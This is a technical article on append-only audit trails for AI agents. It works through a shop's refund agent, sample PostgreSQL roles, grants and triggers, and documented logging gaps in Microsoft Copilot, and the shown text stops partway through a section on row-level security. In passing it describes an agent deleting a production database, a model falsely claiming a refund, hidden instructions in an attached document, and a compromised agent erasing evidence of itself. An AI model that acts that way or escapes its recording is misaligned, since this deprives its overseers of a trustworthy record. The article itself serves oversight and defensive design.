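# Append-only audit trails for AI systems: what database-level immutability guarantees and what it does not

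## What an AI audit trail is and what immutability means

An audit trail is a time-ordered collection of records kept so that someone can later review what a system did. The idea is much older than AI. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's glossary entry *Audit Trail* defines it as a chronological record good enough to reconstruct the events around an operation "from inception to results". The law often requires such records. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, a 2009 computer security paper by Crosby and Wallach, puts the number of US regulations on storing and managing data at more than 10,000.

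An AI audit trail does the job of an ordinary audit trail for systems that run on AI models. In an append-only trail, people and programs can add records but cannot change or remove existing ones. Vendors and security writers often call such a trail "immutable". How far that description holds depends on who wants to change a record and what they control.

### Models, tool calls and agents

A large language model takes in text and produces text. An invocation is one call to the model, with the input, the output, the time and the identities involved. The model cannot move money or delete a file by itself, so developers connect it to tools, which are ordinary functions such as "look up an order" or "issue a refund". In a tool call, the model outputs the name of a tool and the values to pass to it, the surrounding application runs the tool, and the result goes back to the model as new input.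 A tool call also counts as an invocation.

An agent is a system that repeats this loop many times, with the model choosing the next step. *Better customer service with AI agents*, an IBM explainer by Hayes and Downie, describes an agent as a program that performs tasks autonomously for a user by designing its own workflow and using available tools. Some agents make thousands of tool calls over hours or days, reading documents, changing databases and handing tasks to other agents, according to *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026).

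A much smaller case is enough to show the problem. Suppose a shop has an agent that answers customers and can issue refunds of up to £30. One morning it issues three, and the audit trail contains these records:

| Record | Time | Tool call | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:10 | Issue refund | £12 |
| 2 | 10:25 | Issue refund | £40 |
| 3 | 11:40 | Issue refund | £25 |

The £40 refund broke the rule. The developer who forgot to build the limit into the refund tool, or the manager who approved the launch, might prefer a record of £4. Deleting one zero would bring all three refunds under the limit and reduce the morning's total from £77 to £41.

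### Why anyone looks back

Fortune reports that Air Canada's chatbot told customers about a refund policy that did not exist. A company facing a complaint like that needs to know what its system told the customer, and the customer benefits if the company cannot freely edit the record.

An audit trail can be needed months later, when nobody remembers the details. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a hypothetical bank whose assistant answers mortgage questions. A customer follows its advice, and the bank's underwriters then find the recommended mortgage unsuitable for the customer's income. To investigate, the bank has to establish which version of the model was running, which instructions and settings it had, who approved the launch and whether anyone had since applied an emergency fix. According to the paper,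 this information is scattered across configuration files, experiment trackers and email threads in many current deployments. The paper proposes a trail that covers a model's whole life, including its training data, test results and human approvals. A record of invocations like the shop's is one part of that trail.

For agents, the order of events matters as much as any single event. Bindschaedler and colleagues discuss the case of a coding agent that deleted a production database, the live one a business depends on. Investigators must find out which tool call ran, which automatic check evaluated it and whether a human approved it. A useful record therefore has to link an action to its context. The sample entry in *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026), a paper on the security of open agent systems, links one tool call to the session, the plan the agent was following and the token that gave it permission.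 An investigator could then search for every call that used a given token after the plan changed.

Developers already have software for monitoring their agents, but Bindschaedler and colleagues object that these products assume a cooperative operator, who both produces the log and reads it. Such a log is fine for a developer hunting a bug, but it is less reliable as an audit trail for a regulator or a customer in dispute with the operator, because the operator may gain from changing it.

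### The database underneath

Many audit trails are stored in a relational database, and the arguments about immutability depend on a few database terms. The definitions below follow the *Glossary* in the manual for PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database.

A table stores entries as rows that share the same columns. In the shop's audit table, each refund has a row with a column for the time and another for the amount. Programs use INSERT to add rows, UPDATE to change them, DELETE to remove them and TRUNCATE to empty the whole table. An ordinary table keeps no lasting history of these changes. If a program changes a refund from £40 to £4, PostgreSQL writes a new version of the row and later removes the old one, so anyone who reads the table after the update sees £4 and no sign that the amount was once £40.

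A transaction is a group of commands that succeed or fail together. If the shop's application saves a refund record and the matching audit row in one transaction, the database keeps both or neither.

Every person or program connects to the database under a role, which is a bundle of access rights. A permission (a "privilege" in PostgreSQL) lets a role run a certain kind of command on a certain object. The shop could give the refund application's role permission to insert into the audit table but not to update, delete or truncate it, which would make the table insert-only for the application. A trigger is a function that the database runs automatically when a given operation reaches a table. If the function fails, the operation fails too, so a trigger that always fails on UPDATE blocks updates.

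Table owners and superusers are exempt from these rules. The owner is normally the role that created the table. According to PostgreSQL's *Privileges*, only the owner or a superuser can do anything with a new object at first, and the right to modify or destroy it comes with ownership. A superuser bypasses every permission check except the right to log in. Crunchy Data's *Role Attributes*, a hosted copy of the PostgreSQL manual, calls superuser status "a dangerous privilege" and advises people to do most of their work under another role.

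A database is a set of files on a disk. Whoever administers the machine, storage or cloud account that holds those files can access them without a database role.

### Resisting a change and revealing one

"Append-only" describes a rule. Engineers can support it by making a trail tamper-resistant, so that altering it is harder, or impossible for some users. They can also make it tamper-evident, so that someone can detect an alteration afterwards, even if there was nothing in place to prevent it.

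Writers use "immutable" for either property. TechTarget's *What CISOs need to know about AI audit logs*, a trade article for chief information security officers, uses it for resistance when it says that logs kept for compliance "must be immutable to prevent tampering". Ojewale and colleagues list immutability among the properties of a good trail and explain it as entries being "tamper evident or read only". Those are two different protections, and a trail can have one without the other.

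If the shop uses only an insert-only table, the refund application cannot change £40 to £4, but a superuser can, and afterwards the table looks as if it had always contained £4. Suppose instead that the shop keeps its records in a text file that any employee can edit, and at noon it emails its outside accountant a hash of the file (a short fingerprint computed from the data, which changes if the data changes). Any employee can still overwrite the £40, but the accountant can compute the hash again and discover that the file has changed since noon.

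The reference-work entry *Tamper Evidence* notes that marketing departments like the phrase "tamper-proof", while the engineers responsible treat it as an aspiration and talk more modestly about tamper resistance, detection, response and evidence. The entry concerns hardware, but the same modesty suits claims about databases.

The ledger feature of Microsoft's SQL databases blocks some changes and makes others detectable. Append-only ledger tables reject update and delete commands, even from administrators. Microsoft acknowledges that someone who controls the machine can bypass this restriction by editing the database files in storage. The ledger cannot prevent such an edit, but Microsoft says that later verification will detect it by comparing the data with hashes taken earlier. This works only if the hashes are kept where the attacker cannot rewrite them.

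Crosby and Wallach took much the same position about audit logs in general, arguing that resistance to tampering "might be impossible" against insiders with high-level access, so the design effort should go into strong detection. They add that if nobody examines the log, tampering goes undetected however good the mathematics is. The shop's accountant can't detect a change if she never opens the email containing the noon hash. If she does check, she can learn from a mismatch that the file has changed, but she needs a separate copy to learn that the missing number was £40.

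### Who might alter a record

A claim that a record is immutable is incomplete unless it names the people and programs that cannot change it. For the shop, the six candidates are listed here from least to most powerful.

1. Faulty application code. Nobody intends any harm, but a retry routine overwrites the last row where it should add a new one, or a tidying script deletes rows it takes for duplicates. The code can do only what its role permits.
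2. An agent, or an intruder, using the application's credentials. The permissions are the same as the faulty code's, but now something is actively looking for a way to use them. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that an attacker who compromises an agent could erase the evidence of having done so. It also reports that a NIST cybersecurity centre has called for logs that resist tampering by the agent systems themselves.
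3. The table owner, who can remove a trigger, hand back a permission or drop the table altogether.
4. The superuser, who can do all of that to any table in the database, whoever owns it.
5. The host administrator, who controls the machine, storage or cloud account beneath the database and can edit or replace its files directly. Microsoft names system and cloud administrators, along with database administrators, among the people its ledger is meant to guard against.
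6. The organisation itself. It can instruct all its administrators at once, and it controls every copy that it has not given to someone else. Bindschaedler and colleagues designed their recorder for disputes in which the operator may be "compromised or incentivized to rewrite history".

One person may hold several of these levels of power. In a small shop, the same developer may have written the application, created the table, kept the superuser password and opened the cloud account. An insert-only table then protects the trail from the agent and from the developer's own bugs, but it does very little to stop the developer from deliberately altering the trail.

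### Four questions to ask of a trail

Suppose none of the six has changed the row, and it still contains £40. The record is then unaltered, meaning that it still contains what the recorder (the component that writes audit records) first put there. Append-only rules and hashes deal mainly with whether a record is unaltered. A reviewer at the shop has three more questions to ask.

An audit trail is complete if the recorder captured every action it should have and all those records are still present. If the agent had issued a fourth refund, of £90, by a route that bypassed the recorder, the three rows would be intact but the trail would still be misleading. In tests on a synthetic log of 10,000 events, the full system built by Bindschaedler and colleagues detected every edit, deletion and reordering they introduced. But they explicitly list completeness as a non-goal, because their recorder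 protects only the events that reach it.

An append-only store preserves a record whether or not it is true. The recorder may have written £40 when the payment company sent £400, or when the payment failed. Crosby and Wallach accept that a malicious program could "insert garbage" into their log. Their design ensures that nobody can secretly hide or change an entry after its correct insertion, but not that the entry was accurate to begin with. Bindschaedler and colleagues similarly accept that once an intruder fully controls the agent's machine, nobody can trust new entries, though the earlier history can still be checked. To find an honest mistake, the shop needs evidence from elsewhere, such as the payment company's statement. It then has to add a correcting row and leave the wrong one in view.

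An audit trail can record what an agent did without explaining why. Three unaltered, complete and true rows establish that the agent refunded £40 at 10:25, but not whether the £30 limit was missing from its instructions, a persistent customer talked the model into an exception, or the model misread the order. Fuller records of inputs and checks would narrow the possibilities. But Ojewale and colleagues hold that a trail can verify the order of events without showing that one caused another, and that deciding on cause and responsibility still takes human judgement.

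Practice is divided on whether to record the model's reasoning as well, which might help close the gap. TechTarget includes "model reasoning" in its list of things to log and describes it as how the model made its decision. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave it out because reasoning text varies between providers and model versions, it raises privacy and intellectual property concerns, and a provider's contract may forbid customers to log it. A model's chain of thought, the working that it writes out before an answer or action, also may not reflect what caused the refund.

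## Capturing an invocation: what is written, by which component, and what is missed

The £40 refund begins at 10:24, when a customer writes to the shop that her lamp arrived broken and asks for her money back. The application looks up who she is, adds the shop's standing instructions to her message and sends both to the model. The model replies with a tool call to refund £40 on order 5531. A piece of code checks that call against the shop's rules, and the application sends the refund to the payment company, which accepts it. The application then passes the result back to the model, which writes the customer a message saying her money is on its way.

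The shop's earlier table had one row for all three invocations (two calls to the model and one to the refund tool). A thorough recorder writes one row when each invocation begins and another when it ends.

| Event | Time | What the recorder writes | Parent event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 201 | 10:24:57 | Model call begins, with the customer's message and the instructions | None |
| 202 | 10:25:01 | Model call ends: the model proposes a £40 refund on order 5531 | 201 |
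| 203 | 10:25:01 | Refund call begins, after passing the rule check | 202 |
| 204 | 10:25:03 | Refund call ends: the payment company has accepted it | 203 |
| 205 | 10:25:03 | Model call begins, with the result of the refund | 204 |
| 206 | 10:25:06 | Model call ends, with the message to the customer | 205 |

### What goes into a row

Each row needs enough detail for a stranger to understand it months later. For the refund call, events 203 and 204 together might contain the following.

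| Field | Value for the £40 refund | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| User | Customer 2207, logged in | On whose behalf did the agent act? |
| Agent | Support agent, instance 3 | Which program acted, and under which credentials? |
| Model version | The provider's exact identifier | Which model proposed the refund? |
| Prompt and configuration | Instructions 14, settings 6 | What had the shop told the model to do? |
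| Tool and arguments | Issue refund, order 5531, £40 | What exactly did the application send? |
| Policy decision | Allowed under rule set 3 | Which automatic check ran, and with what outcome? |
| Human approval | None requested | Did a person agree to this, and to what exactly? |
| Result | Accepted, payment reference P-8816 | What came back? |
| Server time | 10:25:01 and 10:25:03 | What happened before what? |
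| Parent event | 202 | Which earlier step led to this one? |

The version numbers let an investigator look up the instructions and rules that were in use at the time. If she opens rule set 3 and finds no £30 limit, she has found a fault in the rules, whatever led the model to propose £40. A version number is useless if someone has since overwritten the file it points to, so the shop has to preserve its old instructions and rules as carefully as the trail itself.

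The model, its instructions and its tools also change on separate schedules. Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026) points out in *NovaFabric*, a paper on a system for recording agent runs, that a provider can change a model's weights without notice while the customer separately updates prompts, tools and software packages. Any of these could cause a wrong outcome, so a record with only the model's marketing name rules out very few possible causes.

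Timestamps should come from the database server. An intruder who controls the agent can make it report any time, and the clocks on uncompromised machines often differ by a second or two, which is enough to make an approval appear to come after the action it approved. PostgreSQL's usual function for the current time returns the transaction's start time, so two rows written in one long transaction get identical timestamps unless the developer uses the function that reads the actual clock.

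When no approval was requested, writing "None requested" in the approval field is better than leaving it blank, because a blank could also mean that a manager declined to answer or that the recorder failed. When somebody did approve, Bindschaedler and colleagues want the record to include the approver's identity, the time and the prompt the approver saw. The prompt matters because a manager who clicked "yes" beside "Approve refund?" agreed to something vaguer than one who saw "£40, order 5531". Bindschaedler and colleagues also say that a production system should attach a cryptographic signature or token that ties the approver to that particular action, since anyone who can write a row can type in a manager's name.

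### Two published designs

Ojewale and colleagues divide their whole-life audit trail into three layers. The capture layer consists of emitters, small pieces of code that developers attach to their training, deployment and serving software to produce events in a common format. The store layer appends those events to the trail. The use layer lets an auditor check the trail for alterations, retrieve everything about one model or deployment, compare two releases, and export a selection for a regulator. The system can also log those exports to record who looked at what.

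Every event in this design uses the same core schema: an event identifier, a time, the system, the actor, the type of event, identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment, a free-form details field, two hash fields and an optional signature. Tool names, arguments and policy decisions have no fields of their own, so the shop would put them in the details field. An organisation can add a profile that requires further fields or events, such as an approval event before any completed deployment of a high-risk system.

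The most useful addition for the shop is the decision event. People record approvals, attestations and risk waivers (permission to depart from a normal control for a limited time or purpose) in the same trail as the technical events, with the decision's owner, reasons, scope and supporting documents. One entry would record the manager's approval of the refund agent's launch, perhaps with the scope "refunds up to £30". An investigator could compare that entry with rule set 3 and see that the developers never built the limit the shop had approved.

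The Flight Recorder of Bindschaedler and colleagues stays much closer to the single action. Each event has eight fields:

1. Intent: the tool and arguments that the model proposed.
2. Policy evaluation: which checks ran, their verdicts and the version of the policy.
3. Human approval: whether anyone authorised the action, and on what prompt.
4. Execution: the exact command or call that the software sent.
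5. Effects: the returned value, change or error.
6. Context provenance: the documents and earlier tool outputs that the agent had used, and whether it was working in a test or live environment.
7. Code provenance: hashes of the agent program, its tool wrappers and its add-on packages.
8. Delegation provenance: if another agent passed on the task, which one, with what authority, and where the request appears in that agent's log.

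Recording both intent and execution is useful when the two differ. If the model proposed £4.00 and a faulty conversion from pence turned it into £40, the two fields would show that the mistake happened after the model had finished. The shop's layout records the same distinction in events 202 and 203. Context provenance adds information that the shop's layout doesn't record. If the customer had attached a document with hidden instructions for the agent to be generous, the record would identify the document.

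The shop would do best to borrow from both designs, since neither would suit it unchanged. The Flight Recorder's eight fields don't include a model version or a prompt version. The core schema of Ojewale and colleagues has a model identifier but no link to a parent event. Their approval events concern datasets, releases and rollouts, so they'd help an investigator establish who launched the agent but not whether anyone agreed to this refund.

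The designs also differ in how much of a conversation they keep. The sample serving software from Ojewale and colleagues records a hash of each request and response, with an optional short preview. The Flight Recorder keeps the full content in a separate encrypted store and puts a hash of that content in the trail. If the shop keeps only hashes and nobody has the transcript, the text of the customer's request is lost.

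### A row before the action and a row after it

If the recorder wrote only one row per refund, after the payment company had replied, an application crash at 10:25:02 would leave no record of the £40 the customer had received. If it wrote that row before the refund instead, the trail could show a refund that never happened.

If the application writes an intent row before the action and a result row after it, a crash between the two leaves event 203 without event 204. A script can search every few minutes for intents without results, and staff can follow them up. The unpaired row identifies which refund to ask about, but it doesn't establish whether the money moved, because the application may have crashed before it sent the request or after the payment company acted on it. The Flight Recorder's event includes effects, so it can't be complete until the tool returns. A shop using this format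 would still need an earlier write to keep a record of the attempt after a crash. Ojewale and colleagues' serving software emits separate request and response events, but for model calls rather than tool calls.

The recorder has to commit the intent row before the application sends the request. If both rows are in one open transaction, a crash makes the database discard them. The intent row should also contain a unique reference that the application sends to the payment company. Many payment companies treat a second request with the same reference as a repeat of the first, so the shop can look up the refund or retry it without paying twice.

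The shop can write its own refund record and the matching audit row in one transaction because both tables are in the same database. It can't include the payment in that transaction, because the payment company's ledger is a separate system, and rolling back the shop's database doesn't return the £40. Two-phase commit is a protocol for separate systems in which each participant guarantees that it can commit, then waits for a shared signal. But a payment company would have to hold part of its ledger open while it waited for every small shop's server, and payment companies don't generally offer this. So there is always a moment when one system has acted and the other hasn't recorded the outcome, and the pair of rows makes that moment visible afterwards.

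The application also needs a rule for what to do when it can't write the intent row, perhaps because the disk is full or the audit database is down. If it refuses to issue the refund, nothing goes unrecorded, but any failure of the trail also halts the shop's refunds, and anyone who can fill the disk can cause such a failure. Carrying on gets customers their money but lets anyone who can break the logging act without a record. A reasonable compromise is to stop actions that move money or expose private data and let harmless lookups continue, with their entries waiting in a local queue.

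The application has no such choice for the result row, because the payment has already gone through by then. It can only retry the write and raise an alarm.

Many developers never deliberately decide whether an agent should continue when its actions can't be logged. Logging libraries, including Python's standard one, often keep their own errors from reaching the program, on the sensible view that a logging fault shouldn't crash a website. A developer who uses such a library in an agent is letting the agent continue unrecorded when logging fails, probably without realizing it.

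### Where the recorder sits

All of this assumes a recorder in the right place. The four common positions differ in what the recorder captures and who can turn it off.

| Recorder | Captures | Misses | Who can silence it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own report | The agent's plans and steps, including those that never leave its process | Whatever the agent omits or misdescribes | The agent, or an intruder who controls it |
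| The application | Model and tool calls, with the customer, session and versions | Actions by other programs or by hand | Anyone who can release new application code |
| A gateway for tool calls | Every call that passes through it, with arguments and policy decision | Calls by any other route | The gateway's administrators |
| The database's own auditing | Commands that reach the database, whoever sent them | External payments, prompts and often the person behind the command | A superuser or host administrator |

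The weakest form of self-report is the model's own account, because a model can write "I have refunded £40" when no refund call ran. Giving the model a logging tool and instructing it to use the tool after every action is only slightly better, because the model may skip the call or a customer may persuade it to. Tracing code inside the agent's process is more dependable. But Figuera (2026) objects in *Notarized Agents* that when an agent is compromised, the same code both misbehaves and writes the trace. Figuera still considers such traces useful as a record of what the agent was trying to do.

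An application-level recorder avoids this problem if the developer puts it in the code that runs the tools, where it works regardless of what the model writes. It also has the best context, including which customer is logged in and which instructions the application loaded. But it usually shares a process and credentials with the agent, so an intruder who takes over one may well gain control of the other.

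A gateway is a separate service that receives an agent's tool calls, checks them and passes them on to the tools. The agent can bypass it unless the gateway alone holds the credentials those tools require. For example, if a developer left a copy of the payment company's password in an old configuration file, the agent could use it to issue a refund without going through the gateway. A gateway also records only what passes through it. When an agent asks to run a script, the gateway can log the command but not the changes the script then makes, which might affect 500 files.

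The database can record things that the other three components miss, such as a developer connecting directly and editing an order by hand. PostgreSQL can write every statement it receives to a server log, and triggers can add an audit row for each change to a table. Unlike a log entry, a trigger's row belongs to the transaction that caused it, so it disappears if that transaction rolls back, and ordinary triggers don't run when someone only reads a table. Database records also may not identify who issued a command. If the shop's application uses one role for all its customers, every command arrives under the same name. The application can pass along the customer's number, but the database can't verify it.

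A shop can use two recorders, preferably run by different people, and compare their records. If the gateway recorded three refunds and the agent's own trace shows two, somebody should find out why.

### Why the table can't show that it is complete

A reviewer looking for missing rows may not be able to tell from a gap in the numbering whether someone deleted a row or a transaction failed. In PostgreSQL the numbers usually come from a sequence, a counter that gives each caller the next value. The counter doesn't go back when a transaction fails, because otherwise every program would have to wait to see whether the one before it had succeeded. If a program takes number 207 and its transaction fails, the next program still gets 208, which leaves the same gap as deleting row 207.

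The shop could build a counter without gaps by keeping the last number in a table row, which each program locks and increments within its own transaction. A rollback then restores the previous number, so a gap in the trail means someone removed a row. However, only one program can write to the trail at a time, and someone with enough privileges on the trail's table can close the gap by renumbering the rows.

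Even perfect numbering covers only rows that were once written. A developer's test script with a copy of the payment password can issue a £90 refund without taking a number from the audit table, and the sequence still runs from 206 to 207 with no gap. Bindschaedler and colleagues, who don't claim completeness for their own recorder, call this a "fundamental boundary of software-based audit". Ojewale and colleagues write that an auditor can verify a complete timeline, but they mean complete "relative to the stored log", which excludes actions that were never recorded.

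To measure what a trail is missing, a reviewer needs an independent list of what it should contain. Seyedkazemi Ardebili tested NovaFabric on ten scenarios, specifying in advance the kinds of evidence each should produce. The system recorded every expected model call and tool call, but its completeness score against all the specified evidence was only 0.652, plus or minus about 0.06, because it did not yet capture some categories of event at all. This was a small test by the system's own developer, but it shows that a vendor could truthfully advertise that its recorder had captured 100% of tool calls even if the trail lacked a third of the evidence an investigator wanted.

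The shop already has a good outside list of refunds in the payment company's statement. Comparing that statement with the result rows each day would expose the £90 refund by the next morning. Reads are much harder to check. If the agent opens a customer's file and shows her address to someone else, no money moves and no outside company sends a statement.

### The Copilot logging gap

Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can find and summarise a company's documents for its employees, had a fault of this kind in 2025. According to Microsoft's documentation, the system logs Copilot interactions automatically once an organisation has enabled auditing. Microsoft also says that the records reference the files Copilot accessed to answer a request.

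On 4 July 2025 Zack Korman, chief technology officer of the security training company Pistachio, noticed that Copilot sometimes read a file and returned its contents without the expected audit entry. His account, Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, reports that a user could cause this by how they phrased a request. Korman found the problem while trying to generate audit entries to test a product of his own, and he concluded that it could happen to anyone by chance.

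Accounts differ on how much was missing. Korman describes the audit log as empty, and heise online's *AI assistant*, a news report, describes an empty log entry. Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) makes the narrower claim that the audit event omitted the file's name. If the narrower claim is right, a company could still tell that an employee had used Copilot at 3 p.m. but not that he had read the salary file, and a check that only counted rows would not have detected the omission.

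Korman reported the problem to Microsoft the same day. By 10 July he saw that Copilot's behaviour had changed, although his report was still marked "reproducing". On 2 August Microsoft told him that a full fix would arrive on 17 August and he could publish the day after. He asked for a CVE number, the public identifier that lets customers look up a security flaw. According to Korman, Microsoft first refused because customers didn't have to install anything, and then because it had rated the flaw "important", not "critical". He admits that the second reason fits Microsoft's policy, though he disagrees with it. He writes that in a call on 14 August, Microsoft said it had no plans to tell customers.

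The fault may have been old by then. Heise online reports that Michael Bargury, who founded an AI start-up, had drawn attention to it in a talk at the Black Hat security conference in August 2024. After the fix, Office 365 IT Pros put a similar request to Copilot and found the files listed in the audit record. This result is encouraging, though it comes from a single trial. The fix can't restore file names that were never recorded before it.

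Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) reports a later case, involving Microsoft's product for building agents. In August 2025 the researchers created an agent, changed its settings, waited a day for the log to catch up, and compared the entries with the list of events that Microsoft says it records. Four kinds of event were missing: changes to an agent's authentication, changes to its conversation logging, sharing it with other users, and publishing a new version. Someone with editing rights could therefore have opened an agent to anonymous visitors, switched off conversation logging, published the result and extracted the agent's data from outside, without any of those steps appearing in the audit log.

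Microsoft repaired all four by October 2025. In November Datadog Security Labs repeated the test and found two of them missing again. As of March 2026 those two still appeared only some of the time, and Microsoft's engineers said they couldn't reproduce the problem.

The shop could easily copy Datadog's method. Once a week, someone would issue a one-penny refund by every route the shop knows about, change a harmless setting, and check that the rows appear with all their fields filled in. The second Copilot Studio failure is a good reason to keep running the check after it first passes.

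### Attested gateways and signed receipts

Regular tests help an honest operator, but they do little for a customer or regulator who suspects that the operator turned off recording for an hour. Two recent proposals would let outsiders rely less on the operator's word.

One is to prove which software the gateway is running. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes Omega, which runs agents inside a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the processor protects even from the cloud company that owns the hardware. As Omega starts, the hardware and a small trusted program hash each piece of software they load. The processor signs a report based on these hashes, and an outsider can compare them with those of the published version. This procedure is called attestation. The agents run at the lowest of three privilege levels and have no network access of their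 own. To call a tool, an agent has to go through a more privileged component, the orchestrator, which checks the call against a policy and logs both the action and the decision.

If the shop used such a system, its agent could reach the payment company only through the recorder, and the shop couldn't secretly replace the recorder with one that skips large refunds. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest an attested gateway as future work for the Flight Recorder for the same reason. The outsider then has to trust the hardware instead of trusting the operator to have left the recorder on.

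She also has to trust the published software. Bodea and colleagues assume that a component that has passed the check keeps behaving as measured, and they don't defend against someone who compromises it later. Physical attacks, side channels (leaks through things like timing or power use) and denial of service are also outside their scope. Attestation wouldn't catch an ordinary bug either. If the published version had a flaw like Copilot's, the report would confirm that the flawed version was running. The developer's test script, which has a copy of the payment password, runs outside Omega.

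Figuera's protocol, Sello, moves recording from the caller to the service that receives the request. The service signs a receipt with a key that neither the agent nor its operator holds. The receipt contains an identifier for the agent, the type of action, hashes of the input and output, the status (success, error or denied) and the time. The service encrypts these details for the agent's owner and publishes the receipt in a public append-only log. The owner later searches the log for receipts that match the agent's authorisation token, checks the signatures and decrypts the contents. Creating a receipt took about half a millisecond on Figuera's laptop, so speed is unlikely to be an obstacle.

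Here the £90 refund would leave a trace. If the test script used the agent's token, the payment company would issue a receipt whether or not the shop's gateway had handled the call. If the script used a different token, the receipt would be under a different reference, and the shop would have to search for every token it had ever issued to find it.

Figuera acknowledges that an agent that calls no participating service generates no receipts, so its owner can't distinguish idleness from activity elsewhere. This matters little for refunds, which require the payment company, but it matters a good deal for an agent that copies files on its own machine. A service could also collude with the operator and sign a false receipt. The public log might return only ten of twenty receipts, and those ten would pass every check, leaving the owner no sign of the others. Figuera suggests that owners could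 download the entire log, services could publish to several independent logs, or a log could sign a statement that its answer is complete, but the first version of Sello doesn't guarantee any of these.

The larger difficulty is that services have to take part and have no particular reason to. Figuera puts adoption in 2026 at zero. Until that changes, the shop's nearest equivalent is the ordinary statement from the payment company, an independent party that handled the transactions. That statement covers only the refunds, not the agent's other actions.

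## Insert-only tables: permissions, triggers and row policies

The shop can build an insert-only audit table in PostgreSQL with about forty lines of SQL. The commands work in every supported version, from 15 to 19. Version 19 came out on 19 November 2026 (PostgreSQL, 2026).

### Separate roles for owning, writing and reading

An administrator starts by creating three roles and a place to put the table.

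```sql
CREATE ROLE audit_owner NOLOGIN;
CREATE ROLE refund_app LOGIN;
CREATE ROLE audit_reader LOGIN;
CREATE SCHEMA audit AUTHORIZATION audit_owner;
GRANT USAGE ON SCHEMA audit TO refund_app, audit_reader;
SET ROLE audit_owner;
```

`NOLOGIN` stops anyone from connecting to the database as `audit_owner`. This role exists only to own the table, because an owner can undo everything that follows. The refund application connects as `refund_app`, and reviewers connect as `audit_reader`. A schema is a named folder for tables, and the fourth line creates one that belongs to `audit_owner`. The `GRANT USAGE` line lets the other two roles reach tables in the schema, but they can't do anything with those tables yet. With `SET ROLE`, the administrator temporarily acts as `audit_owner`, so that role owns whatever the next commands create.

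```sql
CREATE TABLE audit.events (
    event_id    bigint GENERATED ALWAYS AS IDENTITY PRIMARY KEY,
    recorded_at timestamptz NOT NULL DEFAULT clock_timestamp(),
    written_by  text NOT NULL DEFAULT session_user,
    event_ref   uuid NOT NULL UNIQUE,
    parent_ref  uuid,
    event_type  text NOT NULL,
    order_no    integer,
    amount      numeric(10,2) CHECK (amount > 0),
    details     jsonb NOT NULL,
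    supersedes  bigint UNIQUE REFERENCES audit.events
);
```

Each line gives a column's name, the type of data it holds and any rules for it. `NOT NULL` means the column can't be empty, and `DEFAULT` gives the value the database uses when nobody supplies one.

| Column | Contents |
|---|---|
| `event_id` | The row's number, such as 203, which the database assigns |
| `recorded_at` | The server's clock at the moment of writing |
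| `written_by` | The role that logged in to write the row |
| `event_ref` | A random identifier that the application generates for each event; `UNIQUE` rejects a second row with the same one |
| `parent_ref` | The `event_ref` of the earlier step that led to this one |
| `event_type` | For example `refund_begin` or `refund_end` |
| `order_no` | The order number, with no link to the shop's orders table |
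| `amount` | Pounds and pence; the check rejects zero and negative amounts but accepts an empty value, since model calls have no amount |
| `details` | Everything else, including the model version, instructions and policy decision |
| `supersedes` | On a correction, the number of the row it replaces, which must exist |

### What the application can write

The new table is closed to everyone except its owner and superusers. Two commands open it a little.

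```sql
GRANT INSERT (event_ref, parent_ref, event_type, order_no, amount, details)
    ON audit.events TO refund_app;
GRANT SELECT ON audit.events TO audit_reader;
```

The first command lets the application add rows, and the second lets reviewers read them. According to the PostgreSQL documentation, a role with INSERT on certain columns can set only those columns, and the rest take their default values. The first command's column list omits the time, the row number and the role name, so the application can't choose them. An intruder who takes over the agent in May therefore can't backdate a row to March.

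`refund_app` has no permission to read the table, so an intruder with its password can't read earlier customers' messages there. The application also can't look up the number the database gave to a new row, so it labels each event with its own `event_ref`.

Suppose the application, through a bug or an intruder, now tries to reduce the £40 refund in row 203 to £4.

```sql
UPDATE audit.events SET amount = 4.00 WHERE event_id = 203;
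```

PostgreSQL refuses with this message, and the row still contains £40:

```
ERROR:  permission denied for table events
```

DELETE and TRUNCATE fail in the same way, because each needs its own permission and the application has neither. By default, PostgreSQL also writes the failed statement to the server log. The shop should set up an alert for these messages, since no legitimate part of the application updates this table.

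### Triggers that reject changes

Permissions tend to loosen over time. Many database libraries read back the new row's ID after every insert, which fails here because the application can't read the table. A developer in a hurry may fix the error with `GRANT ALL`, which also grants UPDATE, DELETE and TRUNCATE. The grants above also don't restrict a careless script that runs as the table's owner. Triggers help with both problems.

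```sql
CREATE FUNCTION audit.reject_change() RETURNS trigger
LANGUAGE plpgsql AS $$
BEGIN
    RAISE EXCEPTION 'audit.events is append-only: % rejected', TG_OP;
END;
$$;

CREATE TRIGGER append_only_rows
    BEFORE UPDATE OR DELETE ON audit.events
    FOR EACH ROW EXECUTE FUNCTION audit.reject_change();

CREATE TRIGGER append_only_table
    BEFORE TRUNCATE ON audit.events
    FOR EACH STATEMENT EXECUTE FUNCTION audit.reject_change();
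```

The first two lines name the function, mark it for use by triggers, and set its language to PL/pgSQL, PostgreSQL's own programming language. The `$$` marks enclose the function's text, and `BEGIN` and `END` enclose its instructions. The only instruction, `RAISE EXCEPTION`, stops the command with an error, and PostgreSQL replaces the `%` with `TG_OP`, the name of the attempted operation.

The first trigger runs that function before an update or deletion, once for each affected row. It doesn't run on TRUNCATE, which empties a table without going through its rows. PostgreSQL allows TRUNCATE triggers only at statement level, meaning once per command, so the shop needs the second trigger as well. effaced's *Hardening the audit trail*, a guide for users of a data-erasure library, gives a similar row-level trigger and warns that TRUNCATE bypasses it. It recommends revoking TRUNCATE from the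 application's role. That is sensible, but the table's owner keeps the permission, so a trigger is safer.

After a mistaken `GRANT ALL`, the attempt to change £40 to £4 now fails with a different message:

```
ERROR:  audit.events is append-only: UPDATE rejected
```

The triggers apply to every role, so the owner and even a superuser get the same error. But either can disable a trigger with a single `ALTER TABLE` command, so triggers prevent accidental changes by these roles but do little to stop deliberate ones.

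### Row-level security

PostgreSQL can also test individual rows. Under row-level security, a policy decides which rows a given role may read, add, change or delete.

```sql
ALTER TABLE audit.events ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;
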